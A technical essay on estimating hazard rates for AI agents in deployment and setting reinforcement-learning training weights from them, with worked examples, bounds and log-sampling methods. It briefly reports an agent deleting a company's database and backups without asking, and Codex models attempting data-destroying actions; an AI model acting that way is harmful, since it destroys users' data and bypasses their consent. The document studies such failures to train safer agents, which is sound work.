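# Estimating how often AI agents meet hazardous situations, to set training weights

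## Why training weights depend on deployment frequencies

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run code, call other programs and send messages. It works through a task in many steps, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use agents, defines them in nearly the same way. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the roughly one million tool calls (single uses of a tool) that the company sampled from its customers' traffic.

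Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make the actions behind high scores more likely. Over many attempts, this raises the agent's average score over the training mix, in which the developer chooses each task's share. But the developer cares about the average over the deployment distribution, which is how often tasks and situations occur in real use. *CoHARL* (2026), a method for training agents together with the software harness through which they act, has a separate formula for each average and does not assume that the same agent maximises both. Its mixture is of harnesses, but the two averages differ in the same way for any ingredient whose share differs between training and use.

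A hazardous situation is a state of a task in which some available action would cause serious or irreversible harm, whether or not the agent takes it. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine job and tried to fix it by deleting the company's database, then the backups, without asking anyone. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, though the company later recovered the data.

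Most tasks contain no hazardous situation. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls irreversible, and that figure includes actions like sending an email to a customer. Because it is a share of calls rather than tasks, it gives only a loose idea of how many tasks are hazardous. If every task took 50 calls, and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks would contain at least one irreversible call. Serious harm is presumably much rarer than irreversibility. Suppose one task in 1,000 is hazardous. A developer who draws 1,000 training tasks at natural frequencies then has a better than one in three chance of getting no hazardous tasks, in which case the agent would learn little about handling them.

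Developers therefore add hazardous situations to the training mix. OpenAI noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The card's account of this training gives neither the share of episodes with such edits nor any correction for it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) applies the same idea in research, mixing clean tasks with tasks that contain synthetic attacks. Clean tasks are scored for usefulness, malicious requests for safety, and tasks with attacks planted in the environment on a blend of the two. The coefficients in that blend set the balance between usefulness and safety within a task and don't account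 for how often attacks happen.

Apparently, no laboratory has published an account of using deployment frequencies to set training weights for agents. The relevant evidence comes from statistics, content moderation and the evaluation of chat models, so applying it to agents is an inference.

### The weight for two strata

Sort tasks into two strata, hazardous and ordinary, where a stratum is a group of situations that all get the same weight. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the share of deployed tasks that contain a hazardous situation of the kind in question, and let *q* be the share of such tasks in the training mix. The developer wants to make the average cost in deployment small:

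*h* × (average cost in hazardous tasks) + (1 − *h*) × (average cost in ordinary tasks)

Training on the raw mix minimises the same expression with *q*, the hazardous share of training tasks, in place of *h*, the hazardous share in deployment. Multiplying the loss on every hazardous training task by *h*/*q* and the loss on every ordinary one by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *q*) restores the correct expression, because the training shares cancel. These ratios, each a situation's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the training mix, are called importance weights. In reinforcement learning, the simplest way to apply a weight is to multiply each attempt's update to the agent's parameters by it.

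*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the general proof, which uses a ratio of probability densities for each input instead of a ratio of shares for each stratum. The two-stratum version requires two assumptions. First, every stratum that occurs in deployment must also occur in the training mix, because weighting can't make up for situations that training left out. Second, the hazardous tasks in the mix must resemble those in deployment, differing only in number. Statisticians call this second assumption label shift (Kimura and Hino call it "target shift"), and a simulated production database that any working engineer would recognize as fake violates it.

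The survey also warns that plain importance weights can be numerically unstable in small samples. This usually happens when a few examples have large weights because they represent much of the deployment distribution. By contrast, enrichment makes rare situations common in training, so their weight is small and the weight on everything else is just above one.

### A cloud agent with a warning cue

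The example used throughout is an agent that runs commands on cloud systems. Hazardous tasks make up 20% of its training tasks and 1 in 1,000 of its deployed tasks. Each weight is the deployment frequency divided by the training frequency, so the hazardous weight is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 and the ordinary weight is 0.999/0.8, or about 1.249.

The agent cannot directly see whether a task is hazardous or ordinary. At best, it sees a warning cue, such as a resource name containing "prod". The cue appears in 50% of hazardous tasks and 1% of ordinary ones. The agent can stop at any point and ask the user, which prevents the harm but takes some of the user's time and patience, counted here as a loss of 1 unit. If it goes ahead with a hazardous task without asking, the harm happens, which counts as a loss of 10 units. Asking is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above 10%.

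Per 100,000 tasks, the numbers come out like this:

| Kind of task | Raw training mix | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, with cue | 10,000 | 50 |
| Hazardous, no cue | 10,000 | 50 |
| Ordinary, with cue | 800 | 999 |
| Ordinary, no cue | 79,200 | 98,901 |

Multiplying the hazardous rows of the training column by 0.005 and the ordinary rows by 1.24875 gives exactly the deployment column. This weighting lowers the hazardous share of tasks with a cue from 93% to just under 5%. The break-even point for asking lies between these two shares, so a wrong hazard rate can make a sensible agent ask needlessly or fail to ask when it should.

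The calculation accounts for severity separately from frequency, in the 10 units assigned to lost data, so a weight of 0.005 does not undo the safety training. A developer who thinks lost data deserves more caution can raise the 10 to 100. Training on the raw mix also makes the agent more cautious, but nobody chooses by how much. Hazardous tasks make up 20% of that mix because the share was convenient for training, and as a result whatever happens in them counts about 250 times as much, relative to ordinary work, as it would in deployment.

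*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studies training schemes that pick the most instructive environments for a learning agent. It shows that, if training covers everything that deployment contains, changing how often each condition appears in training changes the best policy only where the agent's observations leave it uncertain which condition it faces. Its example is a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. A car trained on a great deal of ice may drive very slowly in fair weather because it has learned that ice is common, while one trained at natural frequencies may do well on average yet fail to drive safely on ice. If every dangerous command came with an unmistakable label, the best policy would be the same at any hazard rate. A real training run that falls short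 of the best policy may respond to the mix in other ways too. The cloud agent's cue is ambiguous, so the hazard rate affects even its best policy.

### Hazard rate and failure rate

The share of deployed tasks that end in harm is the hazard rate multiplied by the failure rate. The hazard rate is the share of tasks that put the agent in a hazardous situation, and the failure rate is the chance that the agent then acts harmfully. A cloud agent that never asks has a failure rate of 100% and does harm in 1 task in 1,000. An agent that asks whenever it sees the cue catches half of the hazards, so its failure rate is 50% and it does harm in 1 task in 2,000. The hazard rate is 1 in 1,000 for both agents, and only the hazard rate enters the importance weight.

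Recent work on rare model outputs estimates the failure rate, or something close to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it produced only its single most likely response, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Because so much repetition takes a lot of compute, they also sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighted the results, which took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on two small models. Both methods apply importance weights to the outputs a model might produce for a given input, so they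 don't estimate how often users supply that input. Yang and colleagues note that deployment risk may also average over inputs, but they hold the input fixed.

The two rates also differ in whether a developer can measure them before release. A developer can put an unreleased agent into a constructed hazard as many times as the budget allows and count the failures, but these tests don't show how many users will give the agent access to a live database. One constructed hazard also isn't enough to establish the failure rate for a whole stratum, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a question could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

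### When the true probability is known

Oversampling rare dangers and then giving them less weight is an old idea in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) considers a system that suffers a rare event with small probability ε at each step, and assumes a simulator in which the developer can raise that probability to ε̂. To correct for the change, it weights each step's contribution to learning by ε/ε̂ after a rare event and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) otherwise. The cloud agent's two weights follow from these formulas with ε = 0.001 and ε̂ = 0.2.

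In randomly generated test problems, again with a rare-event probability of 0.001, the method beat ordinary learning even though ordinary learning got 2,300 times as many time steps. A larger test evaluated a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities, where each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm automatically adjusted how much to oversample failures, and came to simulate one on each link about every 54 days. It converged quickly on the value that ordinary learning reached only after much longer runs.

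Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, applied the same weight formula to mobile networks, where an operator must decide whether to keep a backup of a user's service in case a server fails. Their algorithm also learns the policy, whereas Frank and colleagues estimated the value of a fixed one. The motivation is again that a learner that sees failures only at their natural rate may learn that backups are not worth the storage.

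The algorithms in both papers take the true probability as an input. Frank and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable for a network, where links fail at a steady rate that an operator can look up in years of maintenance records. Siew and colleagues give 0.01 as an example value. Jiang and colleagues correct the simulated experience itself instead of weighting it, but they also need the deployment distribution, either known beforehand (as in games of chance) or estimated from samples. The 2008 paper closes by raising the possibility of learning the true probability from data, but adds that "we anticipate that in practice this may be difficult."

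The developer knows the denominator of the weight exactly, having chosen the training share. The numerator, the hazard's frequency in deployment, is hard to estimate for a new agent because it depends on who will use the agent, for what, and with which permissions, and no records of its use exist before release. Any error in the numerator changes the hazardous weight by the same factor. If the true hazard rate is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 1,000, that weight should be 0.025, five times as large, while the ordinary weight barely changes. The older work also treats rare events, such as a severed cable, as independent of what the learner does, but an agent's own actions can create hazards.

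A developer who doesn't know how often hazards occur in deployment can sample logs of real tasks from earlier agents, count the hazardous ones and correct the count for labelling errors. The developer can also weight each task without counting hazards, by training a domain classifier, a model that learns to tell deployment samples from training samples, and converting its output into weights. Deployment simulation uses the unreleased model to regenerate the responses in logged conversations, to forecast how that model will behave in use. Instead of estimating a single hazard rate, the developer can train an agent that performs acceptably across a range of rates.

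## What a wrong frequency does to the trained agent

The cloud agent's developer has to set the training weights using an estimated hazard rate, *ĥ*, which may differ from the true rate, *h*. If it does, training minimises the average loss for hazards that occur at rate *ĥ*, but the agent is deployed where they occur at rate *h*.

### The error in the training objective

For any given agent, let *C_H* be its average cost in hazardous tasks and *C_O* its average cost in ordinary ones. Subtracting the true deployment average from the average that training uses leaves a short expression:

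error in the objective = (*ĥ* − *h*) × (*C_H* − *C_O*)

Papers on reinforcement learning usually use expected return, which is the average total reward. Here, reward is cost with its sign reversed, and the formula has the same form for returns.

The gap *C_H* − *C_O* varies from agent to agent. An agent that never asks has a cost of 10 units in a hazardous task and 0 in an ordinary one, so its gap is 10. An agent that asks whenever it sees the warning cue averages 5.5 units in hazardous tasks (1 in the half where it asks, 10 in the half where it doesn't) and 0.01 in ordinary ones, so its gap is 5.49. An agent that always asks has a cost of 1 unit in every task, so its gap is zero and a wrong rate doesn't change its score. If all agents had the same gap, a wrong rate would change every score by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. The table gives the cost per million tasks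 that each agent would appear to have at three rates, of which 0.1% is the true one.

| Behaviour | Rate 0.1% (true) | Rate 0.3% | Rate 20% (raw training mix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Ask on the cue | 15,490 | 26,470 | 1,108,000 |
| Always ask | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

At the true rate, never asking has the lowest total penalty. An estimate of 0.3% adds 20,000 units to that behaviour's penalty and 10,980 to that of asking on the cue, so asking on the cue then looks better. With the raw mix, asking in every task looks best, whether or not the cue is present. In deployment, an agent trained on that mix would ask its users a million questions to prevent a thousand losses.

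Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive a similar limit for classifiers when the developer knows a class's deployment share only roughly. Any classifier's error rate under the assumed share differs from its true error rate by at most twice the error in the share. The formula above gives half of that, since two error rates can't differ by more than 1. This limit is reassuring when all mistakes are equally serious, but an agent's mistakes are not, and the distortion grows with the severity of the harm. If lost data counted for 1,000 units, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the hazard rate would shift the never-asking agent's score by 2 units per task, twice the penalty for asking every time.

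### One constant on the odds of danger

The odds of danger are the chance that a task is hazardous divided by the chance that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the cue equal the odds beforehand multiplied by 50, because the cue is 50 times as common in hazardous tasks as in ordinary ones. The hazard rate affects only the odds beforehand. A wrong rate therefore multiplies the agent's learned odds by one constant in every state, however much or little the agent has seen by then:

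constant = [*ĥ*/(1 − *ĥ*)] / [*h*/(1 − *h*)]

For rare hazards this is very nearly *ĥ*/*h*. It applies even if the agent doesn't calculate any odds, because training favours whichever actions would be best if those were the odds.

If the true rate is 0.1%, a task with the cue has a 4.8% chance of being hazardous, which is below the 10% threshold for asking. Setting the rate at 0.3% triples the odds and raises the agent's estimate to 13%, so it asks needlessly. Without any correction, the odds are multiplied by about 250, which gives the 93% of the raw mix. Even a task without the cue then seems 11% likely to be hazardous, when the true figure is 0.05%.

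A decision changes only if the constant moves the odds across the threshold. For the threefold overestimate, this happens in states where the true chance of danger is between 3.6% and 10%. If the true chance is 1%, the agent acts as if it were about 3% and still goes ahead, and if it is 50%, the agent acts as if it were 75% and asks, as it should. Strong evidence can also keep the error from affecting the decision. If the agent opens the database and finds this morning's customer orders, the evidence of danger is so strong that it makes the same decision despite a threefold error in the starting odds.

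A developer who knew the true rate but set the penalty for lost data at 28 units instead of 10 would get the same agent as one who used a rate of 0.3%. Training on the raw mix corresponds to a penalty of about 2,250 units. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (Gogolashvili, 2022) derives this equivalence for two-class classification, where wrong weights move the decision threshold just as unequal penalties would. How far it moves depends only on the ratio between the errors in the two weights, so the threshold does not move if both weights are twice what they should be.

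Vogel and colleagues show in a small simulation that wrong class proportions do little damage when the classes are almost separable and much more when they overlap. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that, for policies, frequencies matter where observations leave the agent unsure.

### What the flipped decisions cost

Asking when the cue appears is worthwhile once the hazard rate exceeds 1 in 451, or about 0.22%. An error in the estimated rate does no harm as long as the estimate and the true rate are on the same side of that threshold. If the true rate is 0.1%, the agent should not ask. An estimate of 0.01% is ten times too low but still trains it not to ask, whereas an estimate of 0.3% trains it to ask.

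Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the agent asks the user whenever the cue appears. In a million tasks the cue appears 10,490 times, 500 of them in hazardous tasks. Asking every time leads to a loss of 10,490 units, compared with 5,000 for going ahead, so the needless caution adds 5,490 units. Users answer about 20 pointless questions for each useful one. They may well start approving requests without reading them, and the example doesn't count the resulting harm.

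Now suppose the true rate is 0.5% and the estimate is 0.1%. The cue appears 12,450 times, 2,500 of them in hazardous tasks. The agent goes ahead each time and loses 25,000 units, when it would have lost 12,450 by asking. The underestimate adds 12,550 units to the loss, more than twice as much as the overestimate did.

At a hazard rate of *h*, going ahead on the cue loses 4.51*h* − 0.01 more units per task than asking. Needless asking can therefore waste at most 10,000 units per million tasks, however rare the hazards are, because the cue appears in only 1% of ordinary tasks. Failing to ask can lose much more, reaching 80,200 units per million tasks at a hazard rate of 2%. A developer planning for a range of rates can use this asymmetry.

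Mistakes near the threshold do little harm. If the true rate is 0.2% and the estimate is 0.25%, the agent does the wrong thing every time it sees the cue, but the loss is only 980 units per million tasks. A real agent would meet many cues of different strengths, so its behaviour would change gradually as the estimate moved, not all at once at a single rate.

### Why more training data does not remove the bias

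The developer chose how many training tasks would be hazardous, so the tasks carry no information about the hazard rate in deployment. Ten times as many tasks would teach the agent more precisely how informative the cue is, but it would still learn to combine that knowledge with the same wrong starting odds.

Gogolashvili proves a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits curves to data while penalising complicated ones. When the weights are wrong under label shift, his upper bound on the error has one part that shrinks as the sample grows and another that depends on how far the weights are from the correct ones. The second part remains even with unlimited data or a larger model.

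Under covariate shift, by contrast, inputs change in frequency but the right answer for each input stays the same, so a flexible enough model can learn the right answer everywhere and the weights stop mattering. For the cloud agent, the right answer changes with the frequencies, because whether it should ask on seeing "prod" depends on the hazard rate. Gogolashvili simulated each kind of shift 200 times, with 200 training points per run. Under covariate shift, an unweighted model that could represent the true curve did about as well as a weighted one. Under label shift, leaving out the weights gave clearly larger errors whether or not the model could represent the curve.

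Once the true rate is known, a developer can correct a classifier without retraining it by dividing its predicted odds by the constant. This is an old recalibration formula that Gogolashvili also derives from his own results. An agent that outputs only commands has no predicted odds to divide, so correcting its hazard rate would probably take another round of training, unless the developer had built it around a separate estimate of danger. More data does reduce the bias if it comes from deployment, because such data can improve *ĥ* itself.

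### The right total with the wrong shares

Even when the estimate of the overall hazard rate is exactly right, the weights for individual hazards can be wrong. Suppose the cloud agent faces two kinds of hazard, deleting live data and making a private storage folder public, each with its own cue as informative as "prod". Their true rates are 0.35% and 0.05%, which add up to 0.4%. The training mix contains 10% of each, and the developer puts both into one stratum with a weight of 0.004/0.2 = 0.02.

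A shared weight gives the correct total but leaves the two kinds equally common, as they were in the mix. The agent trains as though each had a rate of 0.2%, just under the threshold, so it learns to ignore both cues. This is right for the folder cue, but ignoring the deletion cue loses about 5,800 units per million tasks.

The shared weight fails because the hazardous tasks in the mix don't resemble those in deployment, which breaks the label shift assumption. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) measures such violations by comparing how common each example is within its class in training and in deployment, then averaging the relative difference over deployed examples. The paper's error bound includes a term to account for this average. Among the hazardous tasks in this example, the measure is 0.75, where zero would be a perfect match. Averaged over all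 deployed tasks, it is only 0.003, since 99.6% of them are ordinary. The overall figure can therefore be small even when there is a serious mismatch in the tasks that the developer added for safety.

Splitting the stratum in two would solve the problem if the developer knew both rates, but each rate is smaller than the total and so harder to estimate. Finer strata also don't always help much. Vogel and colleagues skewed the shares of 33 broad strata in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a linear classifier on it. The classifier misclassified 34.4% of test images without weights, 32.9% with one weight per stratum, and 32.8% with separate weights for the 1,000 image classes. (The full, unskewed training set gave 29.7%, though it also contained more images.) The finer frequencies may have added so little because most photographs show clearly what they depict, whereas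 a command that could hit either a live database or a test copy is more ambiguous.

Errors may also run in the same direction for every kind of hazard, for instance when a hazard detector misses a third of each. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests errors of this type by training classifiers on unlabelled datasets for which only the class proportions are known, then corrupting those proportions. Shifting them all the same way did less harm than independent errors, possibly because it tends to preserve their relative sizes. This is only partly reassuring for an agent's developer, because missing a third of every hazard keeps the hazards in proportion to one another but makes them all look rarer relative to ordinary work. The experiment also corrupted the training proportions, so some of the error could cancel, which cannot happen in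 an agent's weights because only the deployment rates are estimates.

### Weights that multiply over steps

So far each task has had one weight. A developer can also enrich training within a task by raising the chance of trouble at each step, as Frank and colleagues did with failures in a network. To reweight a whole attempt, the developer multiplies the weights of all its steps, so the errors multiply too. If each weight is 10% too high, a 20-step attempt gets about 6.7 times the correct weight (1.1²⁰), while a five-step attempt gets about 1.6 times. Training therefore also overweights long tasks.

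The factor of 6.7 assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. If each weight were off by a factor of 1.1 up or down at random, their product would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. The problem nearly disappears for a single kind of rare event. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.001 per step and the developer believes it is 0.0011. The weight is almost exactly right at every step where nothing happens, and is off by 10% only at the step with the event. Compounding is a danger mainly when every step needs its own estimated ratio, for instance when the developer has to estimate how often each tool response occurs in real use.

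Siew and colleagues avoid multiplying the weights of many steps together. After each step, their algorithm revises its estimate of a state's value using the reward and the estimated value of the next state, and it applies that step's weight only to that revision. The values it learns suit a world in which failures have the assumed probability, so a 10% overestimate of a rare failure's probability stays roughly a 10% overestimate over the whole run. But the true probability may differ from state to state, so the developer may have to supply many numbers instead of one. For an agent that gets one score for a whole attempt, a single weight set by the task's stratum should also keep the error from compounding.

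### How far weight errors can reduce accuracy

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, asked how much accuracy a learner loses when its weights come from estimates. Their answer is a simple inequality:

difference in expected error ≤ β × (distance between the two sets of weights)

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights over all training examples, after each set is scaled to sum to one. Using a hazard rate of 0.3% instead of 0.1% puts 0.002 too much weight on hazardous tasks and 0.002 too little on ordinary ones, a distance of 0.004.

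The number β measures the learner's stability. The inequality assumes that retraining on the same examples with slightly different weights barely changes the learner's predictions, so the loss at any point changes by at most β times the distance between the two sets of weights. Cortes and colleagues prove this for a family of kernel methods that includes kernel ridge regression. For these methods, β is inversely proportional to the strength of the penalty on complicated functions, so halving the penalty doubles the possible damage from wrong weights.

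The 2008 analysis also covers weights that come from counted frequencies. For these, the limit on the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the rarest training example appears in the reference data. For this purpose, a sample of 100,000 logged tasks with 100 hazardous ones is closer to a sample of 100. Vogel and colleagues point out that the analysis assumes the sampling bias is independent of the label, which isn't true when the strata change in frequency. The stability inequality doesn't depend on where the weights came from, but the result for counted frequencies applies to hazards only if someone can tell which stratum a logged task belongs to.

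Cortes and colleagues tested two weighting methods on nine regression datasets with artificially biased samples. Weights based on counts within clusters of similar examples gave a lower average error than no weights on all nine. The second method, which chooses weights so that the average features of the training data match those of the reference data, did worse than no weights on four. They chose biases that weighting could correct most, so the results probably overstate its benefit.

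The cloud agent does not satisfy the stability assumption. Estimates of 0.221% and 0.223% lie on opposite sides of the threshold and produce weights only 0.00004 apart, but the loss on a hazardous task with the cue is 10 units for one resulting agent and 1 unit for the other. The jump would be just as large if the two estimates were even closer to the threshold, so no finite β satisfies the assumption.

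Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that in reinforcement learning, small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the best achievable score, but can abruptly switch the best action where two actions are tied. A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for keeping the choice of action partly random. Xu shows that with this bonus, the action probabilities change at most in proportion to the change in reward, and that a larger bonus lowers this limit. If the cloud agent had such a bonus with a strength of 1 unit, moving the estimate from 0.1% to 0.3% would raise its chance of asking on the cue from 37% to 58%, instead of from zero to 100%. However, the agent would sometimes go ahead against its own evidence, about 2% of the time when danger is as likely as not. Xu's theorem varies the rewards while holding the weights on different tasks fixed. Its proof requires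 only that the change in the combined reward be small, so the theorem should extend to small changes in the weights, though this is an inference.

A related guarantee covers agents that revise their beliefs over many steps, if a small change in belief only slightly changes how they act. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs and takes the best action for that world. Starting from wrong beliefs reduces its total reward by at most 2*H*² × (error in the beliefs) × (range of average rewards), where *H* is the number of steps. In the worst case, the loss can grow with the square of *H*. For 20 steps and a hazard rate of 0.3% in place of 0.1%, the limit is 1.6 times the range of average rewards, compared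 with a largest conceivable loss of 20 times that range. Simchowitz and colleagues note that no such guarantee covers algorithms that switch actions sharply on a small change in belief, as the cloud agent does at its threshold.

The loss is limited even without stability. The agent that is best at the estimated rate scores at least as well at that rate as the agent that is best at the true rate. By the bias formula, it can then score worse than the other agent at the true rate by at most the error in the rate times the difference between the two agents' gaps. For the overestimate of 0.3%, this limit is 0.002 × (10 − 5.49), or 9,020 units per million tasks, compared with an actual loss of 5,490. So behaviour can change abruptly while the loss stays in proportion to the error. This argument applies to any reinforcement-learning policy, provided that training finds the best policy for the given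 weights.

In real training runs, a small change in the training mix may have a large effect. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on a mix of safety, human-values and general prompts, then repeated the training without about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. The two models performed very differently on safety and human-values benchmarks. A small change in the mix would be most likely to flip a decision on borderline prompts like these. But Xu trained only one model per condition, and notes elsewhere that training noise alone commonly makes runs differ.

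## Counting hazardous situations in sampled logs

A developer who already runs an agent, or ran an earlier version of it, has logs of real tasks. The most direct way to estimate the hazard rate is to draw some of these tasks at random, decide whether each contains a hazardous situation and of what kind, and divide the count for each kind by the number of tasks drawn. The tasks drawn are a probability sample, in which every logged task has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the labels are right, the resulting rate is unbiased for the traffic the developer can sample, and the developer can compute a confidence interval for it. The method doesn't assume that hazards in training look like hazards in deployment.

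Incident reports take less effort than sampling logs, but they don't measure how often agents meet hazardous situations. A report exists only if the agent failed, someone noticed and that person reported it. Content platforms have the same difficulty with complaints from users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Across its policies, this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

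To get a hazard rate, the labeller has to judge the situation and ignore how the agent handled it. If the labeller counted only sessions in which the agent deleted a live database, the count would fall as agents improved, and so would the training weight, even though agents encountered live databases as often as before.

### How many hazards a sample must contain

Suppose a sample of *n* tasks contains no hazards. If the true rate is *h*, the chance of this is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−*nh*). That chance drops to 5% when *nh* reaches 3, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

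The cloud agent should ask when it sees the warning cue if the hazard rate exceeds 1 in 451, or about 0.22%. If a sample of 1,000 tasks contains no hazards, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the sample doesn't settle whether the agent should ask. About 1,350 tasks without a hazard would bring the upper limit on the rate below the threshold. The developer should not use the observed rate of zero as the estimate, since that would give hazardous training tasks a weight of zero.

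When a sample contains hazards, the precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on their number, *k*, rather than on the number of ordinary tasks. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about √*k*, so its relative error is about 1/√*k*, which is 32% for 10 hazards and 10% for 100. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, finding 100 hazards takes about 100,000 labelled tasks, and halving the error to 5% takes about 400,000.

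A rough estimate may still be good enough. If 10,000 labelled tasks contain 10 hazards, the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, which is entirely below the cloud agent's threshold. With only 1,000 labelled tasks and a true rate of 0.1%, the developer has a 37% chance of finding no hazards and an 8% chance of finding three or more. Finding three or more would put the estimate at 0.3% or higher, and training on that estimate would teach the agent to ask needlessly.

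Estimating a separate rate for each stratum takes far more labels. Suppose the same 0.1% consists of ten kinds of hazard, each occurring in 1 task in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 tasks then contains one example of each kind on average, but typically misses three or four kinds. If the developer used the raw counts as rates, those kinds would be left out of training by chance.

### Score-guided sampling

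Almost every label in a uniform sample goes to an ordinary task. A developer can find more hazards for the same money by drawing suspicious tasks more often and then correcting for having done so. Pinterest's system does this with risk scores from the models that the company already uses to enforce its rules. Each item gets a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

An item's chance of selection on each draw, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponent ν sets how strongly the sample favours items that many people saw, and γ sets how strongly it favours high scores. The small constant ε keeps the chance above zero even for items with a score near zero. In production, Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. If each agent session counts once, view counts have no effect, and a session with a score of 0.5 is about fifty times as likely to enter the sample as one with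 a score of 0.01.

To undo this preference, the estimator counts every sampled session 1/*p* times:

estimated rate = (sum of 1/*p* over sampled hazardous sessions) / (sum of 1/*p* over all sampled sessions)

The session with the score of 0.5 therefore counts about a fiftieth as much as the other. Pinterest also multiplies each term by the item's views. The score affects only which sessions someone labels, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues gradually degraded the score in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the confidence interval became 27% and then 63% wider.

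Sampling that depends too heavily on the score also makes the estimate less precise. In a simulated population of 300,000 items with 0.5% violations, 10,000 labels and γ = 1 gave an interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Setting γ to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%, but at γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. At γ = 4, a low-scoring violation almost never enters the sample, and when one does, its weight is so large that it dominates the estimate.

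Pinterest monitors this danger on its dashboards using the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed correction factors divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of labels when all the factors are the same, and is close to 1 when one factor is much larger than the rest. In the simulation, it fell to 8% of the labels at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 4. But it barely changed as the score degraded, so the dashboards also show the number of violations in the sample.

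The system has run daily for over a year. In three policy areas, adding the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. A language model labels the items at about 5% of the cost of human review. In the configurations that Dobi and colleagues give as typical, it labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, and the system can detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in a rate.

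Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, but they are probably higher than the cloud agent's. By the 1/√*k* rule, the area with 10,000 labels a day would need roughly 900 violations in each day's sample to detect a 5% change. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, even an elevenfold increase would yield only about 110. But an agent's developer needs only one estimate per training run, rather than one per day, and can pool labels over several weeks if the rate holds steady.

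The correction works only if the system records each item's chance of selection, which methods designed to find interesting cases may not do. OpenAI describes its LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) as combining simple classifiers with reasoning models "to identify high-value data for evaluation," but does not mention rates in that description. Repeated rounds of such a search could yield a hazard rate if each round's selection chances were known, or if a random sample of the rejected conversations were also drawn.

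Another OpenAI method, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), uses reasoning models to detect and diagnose misbehaviour from users' reactions. It can find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, and so suggest new strata. It is poorly suited to counting hazards, because users have no reason to react to a danger the agent avoided or to harm they don't yet know about.

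### A million sessions and 10,000 labels

Suppose the cloud agent's developer has a million logged sessions, of which 1,000 are hazardous, and can label only 10,000. A uniform sample would contain about 10 hazardous sessions, which would give an error of 32%.

Now suppose a score flags 1% of the sessions, and this 1% contains 80% of the hazards. The developer spends half the labels on flagged sessions and half on the rest:

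| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Hazardous sessions | 800 | 200 |
| Sessions labelled | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Hazardous sessions expected in the sample | 400 | 1 |
| Sessions that each label represents | 2 | 198 |
| Standard error of the estimated total | about 27 | about 200 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is also off by about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Nearly all of this error comes from the 200 hazards that the score missed. The flagged group adds so little error that labelling all 10,000 of its sessions, at double the cost, would barely improve the estimate.

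It is better to move labels from the flagged sessions to the rest. The error is smallest, at 16.5%, with about 1,600 labels on flagged sessions and 8,400 on the rest. Improving the score helps more. If the flagged 1% contained 95% of the hazards instead of 80%, an even split would give an error of about 10%.

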